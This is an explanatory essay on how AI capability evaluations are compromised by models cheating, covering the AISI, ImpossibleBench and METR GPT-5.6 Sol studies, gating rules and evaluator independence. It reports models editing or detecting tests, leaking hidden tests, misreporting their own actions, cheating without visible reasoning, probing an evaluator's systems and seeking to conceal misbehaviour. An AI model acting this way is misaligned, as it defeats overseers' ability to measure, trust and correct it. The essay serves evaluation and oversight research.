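A report should give the definition of cheating, the scanner's prompt and error rates, the number of transcripts that people read, and the score before and after correction. It also has to give the denominator for each percentage. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, a Kimi model cheated in 20.8% of all runs but in 46.8% of the runs classed as engaged. Quoting either figure alone would be misleading.

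Publishing the transcripts lets other people find what the first reviewers missed. CAISI notes that the SWE-bench leaderboard hosts the logs of its submissions, so when someone discovered that agents could read the fix in a program's version history, outsiders could assess the effect on past results. An evaluator that wants to keep some tasks secret for later tests can release transcripts for a representative subset. If commercial secrecy or a private test rules out sharing any transcripts, the evaluator can still describe how it configured the test and reviewed them.

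### AISI's study of five models

For its July study, AISI ran an automated monitor over hacking tests of five models, none of which it had prompted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the rates of attempted cheating, including 67 attempts in 475 runs for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
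| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but it is less likely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it suspects that training methods matter more. The figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI calls them lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results.

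AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described a forbidden action as allowed. This makes little difference to an evaluator, because the report is wrong whether the model is mistaken or lying.

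Reading the models' written reasoning worked no better on its own. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none for the action in question. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning did address whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. A scanner therefore has to read the commands an agent ran and their output, and treat the agent's own account as a supplement.

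A configuration error made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model taking the test wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Testers can also deliberately build impossible tasks like AISI's accidental one. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two sets of coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that a function should return 2, but the altered test expects 3. The agents were told to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that passes has almost certainly put the test ahead of the instructions, so the pass rate measures cheating without a scanner.

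GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Many agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test, or that changed its answer depending on how many times the test had called it. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text.

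Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop reduced GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

These rates can't be subtracted directly from a score on ordinary tasks, because an agent may cheat more often when it can't pass honestly. The method also depends on the tasks being impossible. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that both the known correct repair and an empty one failed the SWE-bench versions, but they had no standard solutions for checking the puzzles. When they hid the tests, a few agents still passed, mostly with general solutions that happened to satisfy the altered test.

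Impossible tasks are probably most useful for testing scanners, since they supply hundreds of known cases of cheating. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Opus 4 caught 57–65% and Sonnet 4 caught 42–50%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to stop relying on an outdated setting, but the agent kept it and cited "backward compatibility". If a scanner catches 42% of gamed passes, the 20 confirmed cases in the earlier example imply about 48 in total. Both scanners are now old, but an evaluator can run the same check on a new one.

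### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Correcting a score works if enough evidence unaffected by cheating remains, which was not the case in METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. But Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4 on AISI's hacking tests, which is another reason not to assume that a cheating rate from one test applies to another.

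| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol could not have done any of these tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol's honest runs are a fair guide to the ones in which it cheated |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol could have done all of them honestly |

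The estimates are so far apart partly because of how a time horizon works. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A simple version is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ the time horizon and $b$ how steeply success falls. In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It passes three honestly, fails two and cheats its way through five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheated runs count as failures, 60% if the evaluator drops them and 80% if they count as successes. With $b$ at 0.6, the corresponding time horizons are 4, 31 and 161 hours. Five runs have changed the answer fortyfold.

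METR's standard method is to count cheated runs as failures, which is reasonable when a model cheats rarely. But this understates the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have done, as in the Cybench audit. Discarding cheated runs can overstate a model's ability, because the model may cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hard. In Sol's case, discarding them also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheated runs as successes makes sense only if the trick itself shows the ability being measured, and for Sol it produced an estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

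METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

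This evidence also has weaknesses. The developer supplied the scores, and a model that cheats on one benchmark may have cheated on others. An argument from the trend also assumes no sudden jump, which is one of the things a test is supposed to detect. METR's conclusion is still plausible because Sol was far from the level in question. If it had been close, the same evidence would not have been enough.

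METR has since changed its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. An agent can't pass such a task by reading a hidden test, but expert scoring is slow and experts can disagree.

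### Is open cheating reassuring?

METR also found it encouraging that Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI reported. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's written reasoning. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

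Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* raises an objection based on Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. If it did recognise them, METR saw only the cheating that Sol didn't hide.

The objection limits what METR's observation can establish, though it doesn't show that Sol was hiding anything. Catching clumsy cheating is evidence about how well a monitor detects clumsy cheating. Testing how well it detects concealed cheating requires planting concealed cases whose answers are known, as the red team did in the auditing game on sandbagging. METR reports that Sol had tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. It also says that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether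 models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because this takes deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Choosing what to do when the number fails

A gate's builder should decide in advance what happens if a review discredits the score. Otherwise, the people who want to release the model will choose the rule after seeing the result.

| Rule | When it fits | Main weakness |
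|---|---|---|
| Retest | The route is known and the tester can close it | Takes time, and every retest is another chance to pass by luck |
| Treat the threshold as crossed | A false pass would be much worse than a false stop | Restricts harmless models |
| Require several kinds of evidence | Other measurements exist that don't share the same flaw | The developer can choose the evidence that suits it |
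| Require a safety case | The decision depends on safeguards as well as ability | The developer writes the argument |

Retesting is the obvious choice when the fault is small. The tester can block the methods used by the agent with 25 gamed passes, then run the whole test again on fresh tasks. Rerunning only the flagged tasks would leave the five undetected cases in the score.

Treating the threshold as crossed reverses the burden of proof. Let $p$ be the probability that the model really is above the threshold, $L_{\text{pass}}$ the cost of a false pass and $L_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a false stop. Caution is the better choice when

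$$p > \frac{L_{\text{stop}}}{L_{\text{pass}} + L_{\text{stop}}}$$

If a false pass would do 20 times as much harm as a false stop, the developer should act as though the model has crossed the line whenever $p$ is above about 5%. A compromised test will seldom bring $p$ below that for a model near the threshold. The rule also gives developers a reason to build better tests, since they bear the consequences of a bad one.

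OpenAI has used this rule for hacking ability. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risks, but not for AI self-improvement. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused whatever internal work with the model did not meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

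Precaution becomes harder when the threshold concerns a trend rather than a task. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which amounts to a sustained doubling of its speed. METR investigated this inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, quotes METR's main result, that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their pace between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

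The best estimate is therefore right at the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side. A rule would already apply if it covered any case where a doubling could not be ruled out, but not if it required proof of one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes about the report as her colleagues' work, interprets Anthropic's policy to mean that the company has already crossed the threshold.

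The wording of such a threshold can also determine whether it has been crossed. If AI caused 60% of an increase from normal speed to double speed, AI alone would have raised the speed by a factor of 1.6. Whether that crosses the threshold depends on whether the rule covers total progress or only AI's share of it. "Sustained" needs a length in months, and the comparison period needs fixed dates. Without fixed dates, the baseline rises with each year's faster progress, just as a live monitor's baseline can follow the traffic.

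In practice, METR required several kinds of evidence for Sol. This approach works best when the tester names the measurements in advance and says which results would count against release. A sensible set for a hacking gate might be a corrected test score, an attempt by outside experts to use the model in a realistic attack, and a comparison with models of known ability. Three benchmarks run in the same faulty harness would count as roughly one piece of evidence.

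A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A compromised capability score undermines the first argument but not the second, so the developer can instead show that its safeguards would hold if the model were dangerous. The developer then relies on tests of the safeguards, which can also be gamed.

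Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed dangers that a proper safety case would have revealed. A safety case for an AI model needs a critical reader who doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

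### Who does the measuring

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. Dubois and colleagues warn that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, so Claude may overrate its own contribution. As with a scanner, people who don't know the model's ratings should rate a sample of the work, and the company should publish how often their ratings agree with the model's.

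Outside evaluators avoid that bias, but developers control what evaluators can see and publish. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

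That month Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and by mid-November Anthropic had carried out part of its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says this access includes laptops, office space and internal tools, and describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier do not. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, where Anthropic has given up its right to block publication but can ask for the removal of customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

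The first major report gave outsiders less than those terms suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. The investigation had been going on for months, so it may have begun under older terms. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. But readers can't check the estimate of a doubling against the most informative evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

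Six people are also few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The comparison is fair, since Anthropic itself cited bank supervision as its model. A small team can still answer one narrow question well, as long as nobody treats its silence on other questions as approval.

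Some of the other evaluators also have problems with independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

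All of these arrangements are voluntary, including the White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can restrict further access or let the arrangement lapse. Illinois will legally require outside audits of large frontier developers, but not before 2027. If the auditors check only that a developer followed its own framework, they will approve a release based on a gamed score as long as the paperwork is correct. Auditors who can read a sample of the transcripts and rerun some of the tests might notice the gaming.
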